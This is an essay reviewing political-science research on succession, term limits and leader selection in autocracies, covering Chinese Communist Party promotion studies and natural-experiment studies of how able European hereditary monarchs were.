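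Choosing his own successor gives a ruler only limited protection. Nursultan Nazarbayev, who had led Kazakhstan for 29 years, handed the presidency to Kassym-Jomart Tokayev in 2019 but kept real power as chairman of the Security Council. During mass protests in January 2022, Tokayev forced him out of that post and arrested powerful Nazarbayev allies, including the intelligence chief. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz note that many observers had thought Putin might copy the Kazakh arrangement. An ageing ruler who watched this could reasonably conclude that he would be safer staying in office until he died.

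The effect of punishment risk on who competes for power is harder to show, because nobody counts the people who decide not to try. The risk probably deters cautious people who have a comfortable alternative. Those who still compete would then include more gamblers, more people who overrate their chances, and more people already in danger. A general who expects to be arrested next week may attempt a coup whether he is cruel or kind. So a high risk of punishment seems to favour boldness and desperation more clearly than malice. In a party regime, where most former leaders go unpunished, ordinary ambition may be enough to make someone compete.

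Winning a power struggle doesn't guarantee a long reign either. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*, a chapter from the same thesis on coups, compares leaders who came to power in a coup with those who carried out an "autocoup", in which someone already in office extends his own rule. The autocoup leaders generally lasted longer. That might be because people who take power by force face more armed rivals, or because an incumbent needs to be fairly secure before he attempts an autocoup.

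### Do named successors prevent coups?

Some autocracies try to avoid a succession struggle by naming a successor in the constitution. Meng argues in *Winning the Game of Thrones* that such a rule has to let the incumbent leave peacefully, by making a coup against him less likely, and make the successor strong enough to take over. Using original data on constitutional rules in African autocracies, she finds that regimes that formally designate the vice president as successor are more likely to have peaceful transitions.

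Meng attributes this to the vice president's own resources, which deter other factions from challenging him. A successor without a power base does little to deter them. In Togo, for example, the constitution made the speaker of parliament the president's successor. When President Gnassingbé Eyadéma died in February 2005, the speaker was abroad and could not get home, and the army installed Eyadéma's son.

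In *Autocratic Constitutions and Leadership Succession in Dictatorial Regimes* (2017), an earlier version of this research, Meng recorded separately whether the constitution set out a succession rule and whether the leader had appointed a clear successor in 47 African countries between 1960 and 2005. Regimes with both were significantly more likely to go through several successions, even if they had no long-standing ruling party. In a global dataset covering 1946 to 2015, she also found that having a ruling party did not strongly predict a peaceful succession.

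Many of those parties were probably weak, like Guinea's, so the result may not apply to parties with real control over appointments. An orderly succession is also weak evidence of how well the system chooses. If a president appoints the vice president and the constitution then promotes that vice president automatically, the president has still designated the successor.

Erica Frantz and Elizabeth Stein found that succession rules make coup attempts less likely. Lee explains their reasoning that a coup needs many participants, any of whom could betray it. Where there is a line of succession, someone who exposes a plot can hope to move up. The successor also has a reason to defend the ruler, since he will probably inherit power if he waits. If he plots against the ruler instead, his rivals have a reason to report him.

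Few autocrats have a named successor, which is puzzling if successors protect rulers. By Lee's count, autocracies had a formal successor only about 21 percent of the time between 1966 and 2023, and a hereditary one about 3 percent of the time. Lee argues that naming a successor usually makes a ruler less safe, because the people passed over may strike before the successor becomes too strong. He supports this with a formal model and a few cases. In Zimbabwe in 2017, for example, Robert Mugabe dismissed his vice president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, to clear the way for his own wife, Grace. The army sided with Mnangagwa and removed Mugabe within weeks.

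The working paper *Coup Risk and Designated Successors in Autocracies* (Sharman 2023) raises a related problem. Rulers may name successors when they are already safe, so the successors may not be what prevents coups. Mugabe, for example, created the vice presidency in 1987, when he had just absorbed the main opposition party and was near the height of his power.

To test this, Sharman estimated each country's yearly risk of a successful coup from 23 variables, including the leader's age, national income and whether there was a ruling party. He used a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. He compared each country with itself at other times, using about 2,300 yearly observations from 102 countries. When the risk of a coup was 10 percentage points higher, the chance of having a vice president was 3.8 to 5.5 percentage points lower. That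 is a sizeable difference, since a vice president was in office in only about 20 percent of the observations.

One of Sharman's examples may have another explanation. In El Salvador, the estimated risk rose from about 20 percent in 1979 to 45 percent in 1980, and the country had no vice president for nearly all of 1980. But a junta had seized power in October 1979 and suspended the office, perhaps because it had just overthrown the old order and not because it feared what a vice president might do. If such cases are common, part of Sharman's result reflects the damage coups do to constitutions.

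Both sides could be partly right. Secure rulers may be more willing to name a successor, and having one may then make them more secure. Until someone separates these effects, the link between succession rules and peaceful transitions helps predict where a handover will go smoothly, but it is weaker evidence that adopting a rule would make a handover smoother.

### When sons succeed

Brownlee (2007), in *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies*, tested Tullock's idea that elites accept a ruler's son to avoid a fight. His dataset covers 258 autocrats since the Second World War who were not monarchs and who ruled for at least three years. In 22 cases, hereditary succession was a real possibility. Brownlee divided these by whether the ruler or the ruling party had come first:

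- Where the ruler came before the party, five of seven rulers groomed a son, and all five sons took office.
- Where the party came before the ruler, sons took office in only three of fifteen cases.

Knowing which came first therefore predicts the outcome in 17 of the 22 cases, or 77 percent. If the order made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time. With so few cases, reclassifying one or two could noticeably change the result. Brownlee left out Haiti, although the Duvaliers would have supported his theory. He also left out Romania and Iraq, where Nicolae Ceaușescu and Saddam Hussein fell for other reasons before their sons could inherit.

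The pattern supports Tullock's view that a son is the easiest successor for elites to agree on when they have no party procedure for choosing one. The party's age is therefore a better predictor of succession than its existence, which fits Meng's finding that having a ruling party predicts little by itself. The pattern also means that sons tend to inherit where a bad heir is least likely to be rejected.

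Tullock's point that a young son has time to wait applies less to other relatives. Teodoro Obiang, still president of Equatorial Guinea, took power in 1979 by overthrowing his uncle, and Hafez al-Assad of Syria survived a coup attempt by his brother in 1983.

The same reasoning may explain why primogeniture helped European kings. Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell found that medieval and early modern rulers whose eldest child inherited automatically were less likely to be violently overthrown. They later found that primogeniture also made wars of succession less likely after a monarch's death. Sharman points out that uncertainty can be useful too. Most ruling monarchies today are in the Middle East, where royal families have to agree on an heir and sometimes leave the position of crown prince empty for long periods. The Ottoman Empire had no formal rule of succession for about two centuries.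 When a sultan died, his sons raced to the capital, and the one who won over the court and the army had the others killed.

Unlike birth order, the Ottoman contest favoured a prince who could quickly win over the army and was willing to have his brothers killed. If monarchs lived longer under primogeniture, that is evidence of the rule's stability, but they need not have been better people.

### Term limits and the people who enforce them

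Many autocracies have term limits, and leaders do not always ignore them. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz cite research by Kristin McKie on leaders who reached the end of their final permitted term between 1975 and 2018. About a third tried to get around the limit, and about half of those succeeded, or roughly one leader in six overall. But these figures include elected presidents, and autocrats may well get past term limits more often than they do.

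Autocrats who extend their term limits usually stay in power for a long time. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz identify thirteen who did so between 1992 and 2009. Twelve of them stayed for at least another decade or died in office. The exception was Tunisia's Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali, whom a revolt removed seven years later. These leaders were probably strong before they changed the rules, so the extension may be as much a sign of their power as a cause of it.

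In her book, Meng finds that autocracies with term limits are no more likely to have peaceful transfers of power than those without them. A term limit doesn't determine who the successor will be, so its enforcement often depends on whoever expects to take over. In Zimbabwe, Mnangagwa has been trying to extend his rule beyond 2028. *The Leadership Succession in Zimbabwe* (Maringira, 2025) describes opposition from senior military figures aligned with Mnangagwa's vice president, Constantino Chiwenga. They presumably oppose the extension more because they want Chiwenga to become president than out of constitutional principle.

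Former leaders can also enforce a term limit. When Mexico's President Miguel Alemán was considering a second term, the former president Lázaro Cárdenas rallied discontented members of the ruling party behind another candidate. Alemán backed down and offered a compromise successor.

Political scientists have measured this kind of influence in autocracies between 1950 and 2019. As a proxy for a leader's power, they compared the number of publications that mentioned his name each year with the number for the most-mentioned living politician who had never led the country. They then looked at how a leader's score changed when his most powerful predecessor died, usually of natural causes. Because the leader stays the same, his character cannot explain the change, which makes the study a rare direct test of a constraint effect.

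The average living predecessor reduced a leader's power by about 17 percent of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread) in the short run and 24 percent in the long run. This corresponds roughly to nine months less in office and a 0.8 percentage point increase in the yearly risk of a coup, which is normally around 5 percent. The effect was clearest in party regimes and almost absent in personalist ones. Name counts are a crude measure of power, since a war or famine may also bring a leader more attention.

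Predecessors seem to exert this influence mainly through appointments. In WhoGov, a dataset of cabinet ministers in 177 countries, leaders with a powerful living predecessor bring fewer new people into the cabinet. There was no consistent effect on elections or legislatures. So a party leader's restraint may depend partly on a predecessor who still has allies in the government, and it may weaken when that predecessor dies. The predecessor may also care more about protecting his family and his policies than the public.

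### Careers and character

Records of leaders' careers can show whether they studied at a university, rose through a party, served in the army or fought as rebels. Some differences in leaders' backgrounds between regimes are almost automatic, since a junta is made up of officers and an established party usually promotes its own members. People can also seize power when they are too young to be given it. Brownlee's data include six rulers who took office in coups between the ages of 25 and 30, among them Gaddafi and Samuel Doe of Liberia.

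A leader's career is a poor measure of character. An army officer who protected prisoners and one who tortured them would have the same entry under military service. Similarly, data on transitions can show that a handover was peaceful, but not whether the new leader was a good person.

Bashar al-Assad of Syria would have looked promising on both counts. He qualified as an eye doctor in Damascus and was continuing his training in London when his older brother Basil, the intended heir, died in a car accident in 1994. His father, Hafez, called him home, sent him to a military academy and spent his last years removing Bashar's potential rivals. Bashar became president in 2000 without a fight. From 2011, his government bombed Syrian cities and tortured thousands of prisoners to death.

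## Studies of promotion in the Chinese Communist Party

Comparing thousands of careers can show what superiors reward much better than studying a single career like Assad's can. The Chinese Communist Party offers the best material for this because it has thousands of officials in similar posts, it moves them every few years, and enough of their career histories are public to compare those who rose with those who did not. Most studies test whether officials rise by producing economic growth or by having the right patrons. A smaller group examines what officials were willing to do for a promotion, which is closer to the question of character.

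### The ladder from county to Politburo

Below the central government, China has provinces, prefectures (usually a large city and the counties around it), counties and townships. There are 31 provinces, about 330 prefectures and about 2,800 counties. Each has a party secretary and a head of government, who ranks below the secretary. Three party bodies rank above the provinces. SCCEI's *Experience vs. Connections*, a brief from a Stanford research centre, puts the Central Committee at just under 400 members including alternates, the Politburo at about 25, and the Politburo Standing Committee at seven.

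Officials at each level assess the leaders one level down, as Su and Tao (2024) explain in *Meritocracy or Patronage?* A county secretary's career therefore depends mostly on the party committee of his prefecture, and national leaders may never have heard of him. The Standing Committee decides which provincial leaders to promote. Its procedures are secret, but observers generally believe that it meets once a week and decides by consensus, according to Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim (2014) in *Political Selection in China*.

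After Mao's death, the party introduced mandatory retirement ages, gave preference to educated candidates and told officials to rise one rank at a time. Jia and colleagues followed provincial secretaries and governors from 1993 to 2009. These officials stayed in a post for 4.3 years on average, and about a quarter of these spells ended in promotion. No governor went straight into the Politburo, because governors had to become provincial party secretaries first.

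*Career Paths in Hierarchies* (Li, Liu and Yao, 2023) used records from 1994 to 2017 and found that Chinese officials who moved up quickly at one level tended to wait longer at another. The party seems to differ in this from many large organizations, where people who rise quickly early on keep rising quickly. This pattern probably favours people who can tolerate waiting, although the retirement ages penalize anyone who waits too long.

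### How the party evaluates officials

In 1979 the party gave its personnel offices, called organization departments, the task of formally assessing officials. It began trying this out with county leaders in 1988. A national form from 2009 has five headings: virtue, ability, diligence, achievement and integrity. An official's peers and immediate subordinates fill it in, grading him from "excellent" to "incompetent".

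Su and Tao describe how county secretaries are graded in Yueyang, a city in Hunan province. Each year the city's organization department gathers a county's senior officials, department heads and township leaders to grade the secretary. National rules require that they first receive a fact sheet on his achievements.

The grade for virtue is the closest this procedure comes to a test of character. It covers moral qualities and adherence to principles, but also political steadfastness and respect for the party's internal discipline, so an official could score well by being obedient, even if he isn't kind. One strength of the procedure is that subordinates vote, and they see how an official treats people who cannot advance his career, which his superiors seldom do. But they will probably still be working for him after the vote, so they have good reason to rate him generously.

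Some local governments also use points. In 2017 Laiwu, a district in Shandong province, scored its township leaders out of 1,000. Party-building was worth about 230 points, construction projects and attracting investment 100 each, and fiscal revenue 80. A leader could also fail, whatever his total, under the "one-vote veto", which covered areas including family planning, workplace safety, pollution, food safety and deaths in fires. A veto gives officials equally strong reasons to prevent fatal fires and to conceal them.

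These ratings are not formally linked to promotion, which has its own rules, so superiors can promote someone with a middling rating. Su and Tao think this is to be expected in an autocracy, since a ruler who had to follow a published merit ranking would lose control over appointments.

### Growth and promotion in the provinces

The argument that the party promotes on merit rests on the idea of a promotion tournament. Chinese provinces run much of their own economic policy, so the central leadership can compare their growth rates and promote the leaders of the fastest-growing ones. In theory, this identifies able leaders and gives every provincial leader a reason to try harder.

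Li and Zhou's *Political turnover and economic performance* (2005) provided the best-known evidence for this. It found that faster growth made top provincial leaders more likely to be promoted and less likely to be dismissed between 1979 and 1995. The effect was modest. Jia and colleagues calculated that an increase in growth of one standard deviation raised the chance of promotion by 1.8 percentage points.

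A team including Su and Tao reported in 2010 that it could not reproduce this result after correcting errors in the data. *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (Shih, Adolph and Liu, 2012) also found no support for the tournament theory in Central Committee rankings, with no evidence that strong growth earned officials a higher rank at any party congress of the reform period. Factional ties, education and the amount of revenue a province collected all helped. Shih, Adolph and Liu concluded that promotion served the immediate needs of the regime and its leaders more than broader goals such as growth.

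Jia and colleagues, who published their study in 2015, argued that both camps had missed an interaction between growth and connections. They counted a provincial leader as connected if he had once worked in the same branch of the party or government, at the same time, as someone now on the Standing Committee. The core of their statistical model is

P = αC + βG + γ(C × G),

where P is the chance of promotion in a given year, C is 1 for a connected leader and 0 for anyone else, and G is the province's average growth since he took office, compared with the average for the whole sample. The full model also allows for differences between provinces, years and lengths of service. If γ is positive, growth does more for a connected leader than for an unconnected one.

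They estimated that γ was positive and fairly large. About 7 percent of leaders won promotion in an average year. The table shows how many percentage points growth and connections add to the chance of promotion, compared with the chance for an unconnected leader whose province grew at the average rate. It uses the working-paper estimates by Jia and colleagues.

| Growth in the province | Unconnected leader | Connected leader |
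|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | −0.8 | −2.9 |
| Average | 0 | +3.2 |
| One standard deviation above average | +0.8 | +9.3 |

Fast growth helped connected leaders a lot but did almost nothing for unconnected ones. Connections did little for leaders with poor results. The evidence for this interaction is only moderately strong, because there are just 31 provinces. The interaction is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, but only at the 10 percent level with a method better suited to so few provinces.

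Jia and colleagues think that connections make junior officials more loyal, so a top leader can promote able ones without fearing them. This would be a way around the trade-off between loyalty and competence. As evidence, they found that the interaction between connections and growth was stronger when the provincial leader was much younger than his patron, and so less of a rival. They also considered another explanation, that patrons are better at interpreting the growth figures of former colleagues. If so, the advantage should fade as a leader's record gets longer, but it did not.

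The finding has a weakness that affects most of this literature. An official with charm and energy may attract patrons, raise growth and win promotion, even if neither the patrons nor the growth helped him. Su and Tao tried to address this by comparing each provincial leader with himself over time, between 1978 and 2020. When the top leader changes, some officials gain a former colleague at the top and others lose one, through no action of their own. In this comparison, having worked closely with the top leader improved an official's chances of promotion, but growth did not in any period.

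Jia and colleagues had considered a similar test, but only 25 of their 187 officials gained or lost a connection while in office, too few for a clear answer. Su and Tao's longer period gives their result more weight. Growth could still matter for some well-connected leaders, because an average effect of zero does not rule out an effect that depends on connections.

### City and county leaders

Merit may matter more for promotion at lower levels of the party. Landry, Lü and Duan (2018), in *Does Performance Matter?*, compared officials at several levels, hypothesizing that the weight of economic performance depends on an official's rank. According to Lu and Shen (2020), in *Do networks or performance impact the promotion of Chinese officials?*, the study found that performance mattered for county leaders but not for those above them. The vizier models would predict this result. MacroPolo's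 *Ties That Bind*, a think-tank analysis of the Politburo, describes much the same pattern.

The evidence is most disputed for prefectures, the level between county and province. The economist Michael Wiebe collected data on prefecture leaders for his thesis, *Essays in Chinese political economy*, and found no correlation between growth and promotion in any of the many models he tried. He then reanalysed the main papers that had reported one. In *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China* (2021), he writes that their results either disappeared after reasonable changes to the statistical model or came from errors in the data. One of these papers was by Ting Chen and James Kung, whose separate findings on land sales are discussed below.

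Wiebe's work has not ended the dispute. Yi, in *Political Structure and Balance of Power*, collected career data on 536 prefecture party secretaries and 583 mayors, and found that secretaries of faster-growing cities had better promotion prospects. In city data for 2000 to 2018, officials in faster-growing cities were also more likely to be promoted, and the link was again clearer for party secretaries. A reader of Wiebe's summary pointed out that growth is partly luck, so a real reward for ability could be hard to detect. Wiebe thinks merit promotion may exist at the county level, but concedes that the evidence there is only correlational.

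He also suggests that local leaders had another reason to pursue growth, which was to replace revenue that a 1994 tax reform had moved to the central government. If that was their main motive, they could have pursued growth even without a promotion tournament.

These studies make it plausible that the party rewards county officials for economic competence, but much less plausible that it chooses its national leaders that way. A person who reaches the top has probably passed an early test of ability, then later ones in which patrons mattered more. Neither kind of test does much to select for benign leaders, since a county secretary can raise growth by building roads or by taking farmers' land.

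### Patrons and rivals

Ties to a patron can remain an advantage even after the patron dies. Su and Tao report some of Shih and colleagues' estimates for the Central Committee that took office in 2002. Members with ties to Deng Xiaoping, who had died five years earlier, ranked 14 percentile points above the average member. Members from the Communist Youth League, the base of the incoming leader Hu Jintao, ranked 7 points above average. Ties to the outgoing leader, Jiang Zemin, brought no visible advantage. Shih and colleagues attributed this to Jiang's promotion of household staff who were much less qualified than other members.

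Raymond Fisman and co-authors reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in 2020. They found that a Central Committee member was 5 to 9 percentage points less likely to join the Politburo if he shared a hometown or college with someone already on it. Their main innovation was to compare people from the same place or college. Suppose graduates of Tsinghua, a leading university in Beijing, are unusually able, and several are already in the Politburo. A simple comparison would then make the tie seem to cause promotions that were due to ability.

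In *Factions in Nondemocracies* (2018; final version 2023), Francois, Trebbi and Xiao instead asked whether an official belonged to a faction. They counted as members people who had worked in the Youth League, in Shanghai or in the military, and the descendants of senior leaders. According to Su and Tao, membership raised the chance of promotion by 10 percent. Standing Committee members had about three-quarters of the Politburo's total influence over promotions.

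The results may disagree partly because Fisman and co-authors included the Central Committees of the Mao era, when Mao was campaigning against factions. But both results can also be true. Francois and colleagues found that members of a faction compete with one another for promotion, and that different factions share out posts in regular patterns. A strong faction could then improve its members' chances overall, while a man from the same town as a sitting Politburo member would miss out because the faction had already filled its seat.

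The results also depend on the kind of tie measured. Su and Tao found a lasting benefit only from having worked closely with a top leader, and in Jia and colleagues' data, shared birthplaces and colleges made no significant difference. A former boss knows more about a candidate than an assessment form could record, perhaps including whether the candidate is cruel, but he mostly wants someone who will be loyal to him.

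Rival patrons may also block a candidate who could later turn on their people, much as a ruling committee avoids a dangerous colleague. This can happen only while more than one patron has real power.

### Loyalty under Xi

Xi Jinping attacked factions soon after he took power. In 2014 he denounced officials who formed cliques, and the party revised its rules to say that it should appoint virtuous and capable people "from all corners". He imprisoned several powerful rivals and many of their associates. Then he filled the top posts with his own people. About a third of the Politburo had ties to Hu Jintao and the Youth League when Hu stepped down in 2012. Su and Tao write that the associates of Xi's predecessors were gone after the 2022 congress. The new members were largely Xi's former secretaries, his subordinates from Fujian and Zhejiang provinces, and people linked to him by profession or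 family.

Su and Tao estimate that economic growth made no difference to the promotion of provincial leaders under Deng, Jiang, Hu or Xi, and that having worked with the top leader helped under all four. These estimates do not support the view that Xi replaced a merit system with a loyalty system. They cover appointments up to 2020, so they don't include the Politburo of 2022.

The number of patrons has clearly fallen. Earlier general secretaries had to share appointments with their predecessors and rivals, and their influence seems to have weakened the longer they served. According to *Factions of Different Stripes*, retirement rules gave a general secretary more influence over who rose from alternate to full member of the Central Committee in his first term than in later ones. Xi, however, won his most complete victory at the end of his second term. An ambitious official now needs to satisfy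 only him, so promotion at the highest level has come to resemble designation by the ruler.

In a 2024 study of Chinese military officers' careers, Daniel Mattingly found that leaders tend to favour loyal officers when they fear domestic threats and competent ones when they fear foreign enemies. This matches the prediction that an insecure ruler prefers a weaker subordinate. Personal ties do not guarantee lasting trust, though, and the purges of 2025 and 2026 included generals whom Xi had promoted himself.

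### What officials did to rise

A few studies look at conduct that harmed people or broke the rules. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, by James Kung and Shuo Chen (2011), examines the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward. Provincial leaders had some freedom over how much grain the state took from the villages. Kung and Chen compared provinces whose leaders were full members of the Central Committee with those whose leaders were only alternates. Alternates had more to gain from impressing Beijing, because full membership brought far more status and power, while the next step up for full members was the Politburo, which very few could hope to enter.

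Provinces led by alternates took about 3 percent more excess grain and had about 1.1 more excess deaths per thousand people, or roughly 33,000 more deaths a year in a province of 30 million. Kung and Chen attribute the difference to career incentives, not ideology or personality. If they are right, fairly ordinary ambition was enough to make officials take food from starving people. But alternates might have differed from full members in other ways, such as having more to prove as revolutionaries.

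The one-child policy offers a more direct test of what the party rewarded. Local officials often enforced it with heavy fines, forced abortions and sterilizations. Suárez Serrato, Wang and Zhang found in *The Limits of Meritocracy* that mayors who reported better results were more likely to win promotion, but a measure of performance that the mayors could not manipulate did not predict promotion. The researchers believe that the government wanted to reward performance but underestimated how much officials misreported it.

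This is stronger evidence of selection for dishonesty than for cruelty. A mayor who left families alone and invented his figures could do as well as one who enforced the policy brutally and reported the truth. A mayor who spared families and admitted it was the least likely to be promoted, though he might have been the best of the three.

Growth figures are open to the same abuse. Party investigators found that officials had falsified economic statistics in Liaoning province while Wang Min was its party secretary, from 2009 to 2015. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) estimates how far local growth figures were manipulated, and its estimate for Liaoning rose by about 2.5 percentage points on average after 2010. That is slightly more than the standard deviation of growth in Jia and colleagues' sample, so overstating growth by this much could move an average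 province well up the growth rankings. Wang did not reach the Politburo, and a court later sentenced him to life in prison for corruption. Yi's research suggests that prefecture secretaries time such fabrication strategically and tend to inflate their results before their last chance of promotion.

Officials can also win favour by selling public land at a discount. *Busting the "Princelings"* (Chen and Kung, 2019) examined more than a million land sales by local governments between 2004 and 2016. Firms linked to Politburo members' families paid 55 to 60 percent less than other buyers. Provincial party secretaries who gave these discounts were about 23 percent more likely to be promoted to a national post. The secretaries might have had other ties to the same families, so the discounts may not have caused the promotions.

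Chen and Kung also found that discounts shrank by roughly a third or more in provinces that Xi's inspectors had targeted or where he had appointed a new secretary. So appointing loyalists can reduce some kinds of corruption, at least when the ruler wants it reduced and other families had been benefiting.

Career incentives affect ordinary policy too. Provinces whose governors are young enough to be promoted allocate about ten times as much foreign aid a year as those whose governors are too old, apparently because aid contracts raise the profits of local state firms. Petra Persson and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya found that leaders who govern their native province spend more on health and education and less on infrastructure than outsiders.

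In most of these examples, an official's rank, age or local ties changed his incentives. An official who seized grain as an alternate member might have left it in the villages if he had been a full member. The studies of the one-child policy and of land sales come closer to showing a selection effect, because they show who was promoted. But the promoted officials might have behaved well under superiors who rewarded something else.

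### Values and the top post

None of these studies measures an official's values. Su and Tao list personal values and ambition among the unobservable traits that could affect growth, patrons and promotion all at once. They compare each official with himself at different points in his career, which cancels out whatever stays the same about him. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of a patron, but it also removes stable differences in character, so it could not show whether kinder people rise more slowly.

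A bias towards callous people could also be important but too small to detect. In Jia and colleagues' data, growth on its own raised the yearly chance of promotion by about 1.7 percentage points, which they could not distinguish from zero. Suppose that callousness raised an official's chance from 7 percent to 8.4 percent, an advantage of one-fifth. Researchers would probably not detect this even if they could measure callousness perfectly. But if callous officials had the same advantage at each of five promotions, their share relative to everyone else would grow by a factor of 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. A slight bias towards considerate people would build up in the same way, and current data could not rule out either bias.

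Too few people have held the highest post for statistical analysis. Six men have led the party as chairman or general secretary since Mao's death. Mao had chosen the first, Hua Guofeng. Deng backed the rise of Hu Yaobang and Zhao Ziyang, then turned against both. Party elders forced Hu out in 1987, blaming him for being too soft on student protests. Zhao lost his post in 1989 after opposing martial law against the demonstrators in Beijing. He had promoted relatively few of his own followers, perhaps to avoid alarming Deng, which left him with less support when he needed it.

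Deng then approved Jiang Zemin and chose Hu Jintao as Jiang's successor. Xi is the only one of the six who reached the post without the backing of Mao or Deng, both members of the party's founding generation.

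## Natural experiments with hereditary rulers

Other people choose a party leader, and they may choose a forceful man because the country is in trouble. If the country then recovers, it is hard to tell how much he contributed. Hereditary monarchy partly avoids this problem. Under primogeniture, the eldest son inherits regardless of his ability, so whether a country gets a good king has little to do with what it needs at the time. Economists call this a natural experiment because it resembles a study in which a researcher assigns rulers at random.

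### Thirteen states and 339 reigns

*History's Masters* (2025), by the economists Ottinger and Voigtländer, is the most ambitious study of this kind. It covers Castile, Aragon (later Spain), Portugal, France, Austria, England, Scotland, Holland, Denmark, Sweden, Prussia, Russia and Turkey, from the late tenth century to the end of the eighteenth. Its grades for the rulers' ability come from Frederick Adams Woods, an American biologist who published them in 1913. Woods read reference works and national histories, then gave each ruler a plus, a minus or a mixed mark for intellect. Of the 339 reigns for which he graded both the ruler and the state, 123 had a clearly capable ruler and 128 a clearly incapable one.

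Birth did not always decide who governed. Ottinger and Voigtländer report in *Supplement to History’s Masters* that 77 percent of the rulers whose route to power they could establish came to it by hereditary succession. About a fifth of the reigns were regencies, in which somebody else usually governed for a child king. The main results hold when the regencies are excluded, and also when the sample includes only rulers with a documented hereditary succession.

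Woods also graded how each state fared under each ruler, taking into account its finances, armed forces, trade, farming, law and order, living conditions, political liberty and international prestige. Because Woods graded both the rulers and the states, Ottinger and Voigtländer added two outcomes that he had no part in measuring: the changes in a state's territory and urban population during a reign.

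In a simple comparison of rulers of the same state, one standard deviation more ability went with 0.62 standard deviations better state performance, about 11 percent more territory and about 10 percent more urban population. This doesn't show that able rulers caused the improvement, because a historian who knows that Prussia became a great power may be inclined to describe its kings as able.

### Inbreeding as a source of chance

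To get around this, the researchers needed an instrumental variable, something that affected a ruler's ability but had no other connection with how his state fared. They used inbreeding, since Europe's royal families had intermarried for centuries. A child of close relatives is more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful gene, which raises the risk of intellectual disability.

The coefficient of inbreeding is the probability that a person's two copies of a gene both come from the same ancestor. It is 0% for the child of unrelated parents, 6.25% for the child of first cousins, 12.5% for the child of an uncle and niece, and 25% for the child of siblings. Carlos II of Spain, who died in 1700, had a coefficient of 25.36%. He began to talk at four and to walk at eight, and as king he could neither govern nor keep capable ministers in office. Carlos III, who came to the Spanish throne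 in 1759, had a coefficient of 3.9%, and historians rate him among the best rulers of his time.

Among the 238 reigns with known inbreeding, one standard deviation more inbreeding went with 0.314 standard deviations less ability and 0.253 standard deviations worse state performance. If inbreeding harmed the state only by making the ruler less able, the effect of ability on state performance is 0.253/0.314, or about 0.8. The same method gives the results for territory and towns, using slightly fewer reigns.

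| Outcome | With one standard deviation more inbreeding | Implied effect of one standard deviation more ability |
|---|---|---|
| State performance | 0.25 standard deviations worse | 0.8 standard deviations better |
| Territory | 5% smaller | 16% larger |
| Urban population | 4% smaller | 14% larger |

The figures for territory and towns in the middle column don't depend on anyone's opinion of a king, so inbred rulers would still have done worse on both even if Woods's grades were worthless.

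However, the assumption behind the division could fail. A king might marry his cousin because his state was in trouble and he needed a family alliance. His son would be inbred and inherit a troubled state, and the trouble might be what held the state back. Ottinger and Voigtländer therefore split inbreeding into the part due to the parents' obvious relationship and a "hidden" part due to marriages in earlier generations. The parents of Carlos II were uncle and niece, which accounts for 12.5 points of his coefficient, and the other 12.86 points were hidden.

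Hidden inbreeding is useful because it is much harder to attribute to the parents' goals. They probably had little idea of its extent, since geneticists had no correct way to measure inbreeding until 1921. Using only the hidden part, Ottinger and Voigtländer estimated that one standard deviation more ability improved state performance by 0.82 standard deviations and increased territory by about 21 percent and urban population by about 20 percent. The results were similar when they also held the parents' own relationship constant. Estimates based on hidden inbreeding are less certain, however, because it is a weaker predictor of ability.

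They ran many other checks. The results held for rulers known to be first-born sons, so families probably weren't distorting the comparison by passing over their weakest children. A state's earlier performance didn't predict how able its next ruler would be. They also compared rulers of different states over the same period, such as Carlos III and the much less impressive Louis XV of France, so that events affecting the whole continent could not explain the difference.

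The method is better at showing the damage a very poor ruler can do than the benefits of a brilliant one. Most of the harm came from the most inbred 30 percent of rulers. Inbreeding could also affect a ruler in ways biographers did not record. In an exploratory analysis, intellectual ability accounted for about three-quarters of inbreeding's effect on the state, and traits such as emotional stability accounted for much less.

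### What the able rulers did with their ability

States with able rulers had better finances, administration and law and order, and their people's living conditions tended to improve. In six states with yearly estimates of national income, a one standard deviation increase in the ruler's ability was associated with about 0.2 percentage points more annual growth in income per person. This was about the average growth rate of the period, though the income figures rest on many assumptions.

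Able rulers also took part in fewer foreign wars, but their armies won more of the battles they fought. The urban population under their rule grew mainly because they acquired towns from other states, as the towns they already had grew no faster than usual.

Territorial gain is therefore a poor measure of benevolence. Under Maria Theresa, whom Woods judged "able and very industrious", Austria lost Silesia to Prussia but took land from Poland, and ended up about 7 percent larger. This counts as a success by that measure, and so would the same gain by a ruler who massacred the people he conquered. Living conditions are closer to what a benign ruler would care about. Able rulers had a better record on them, which suggests that their competence often helped their subjects, though a king can want prosperous subjects because they pay more tax.

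### When parliaments could stop the king

Ottinger and Voigtländer also scored the institutional limits on royal power from 1 to 7 for each year. They counted a ruler as constrained if the average score from five to ten years before his reign was above 4. Using scores from before his reign reduces the risk that his own strength or weakness had affected them.

For an unconstrained ruler, one standard deviation more ability increased territory by about 14 percent and urban population by about 16 percent. For a constrained ruler, the estimated effects were slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. In England, the monarch's ability mattered about as much as in France or Spain until 1600, but the link disappeared after that as Parliament gained power.

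This evidence is weaker than the main result, because constrained rulers account for only about 5 percent of reigns, or roughly 17, by the figures in the supplement. The simple comparison without inbreeding is also mixed, since the ability of constrained rulers seemed to matter less for territory but not for urban population. A second measure, based on how often parliaments met, does support the main finding. Where parliaments met more than once every two years on average, the ruler's ability made no clear difference.

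If the finding is right, constraints on rulers explain it. The rulers in this comparison were mostly hereditary, so the difference is unlikely to come from parliamentary states choosing their kings more carefully. The finding also suggests that states with strong institutions give up the benefits of an exceptionally able king in return for protection against a hopeless one.

### Can Woods's grades be trusted?

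*An “American Galton”* (McCann and Fiorito, 2025), a study of Woods's life and work, describes him as a leading eugenicist who believed that royal families were inherently superior and that history was a process of natural selection. He had no fixed rule for turning a biographer's adjectives into a grade, which left him a lot of discretion. The economist Scott Nearing complained in 1913 that Woods had assumed his conclusion before he began.

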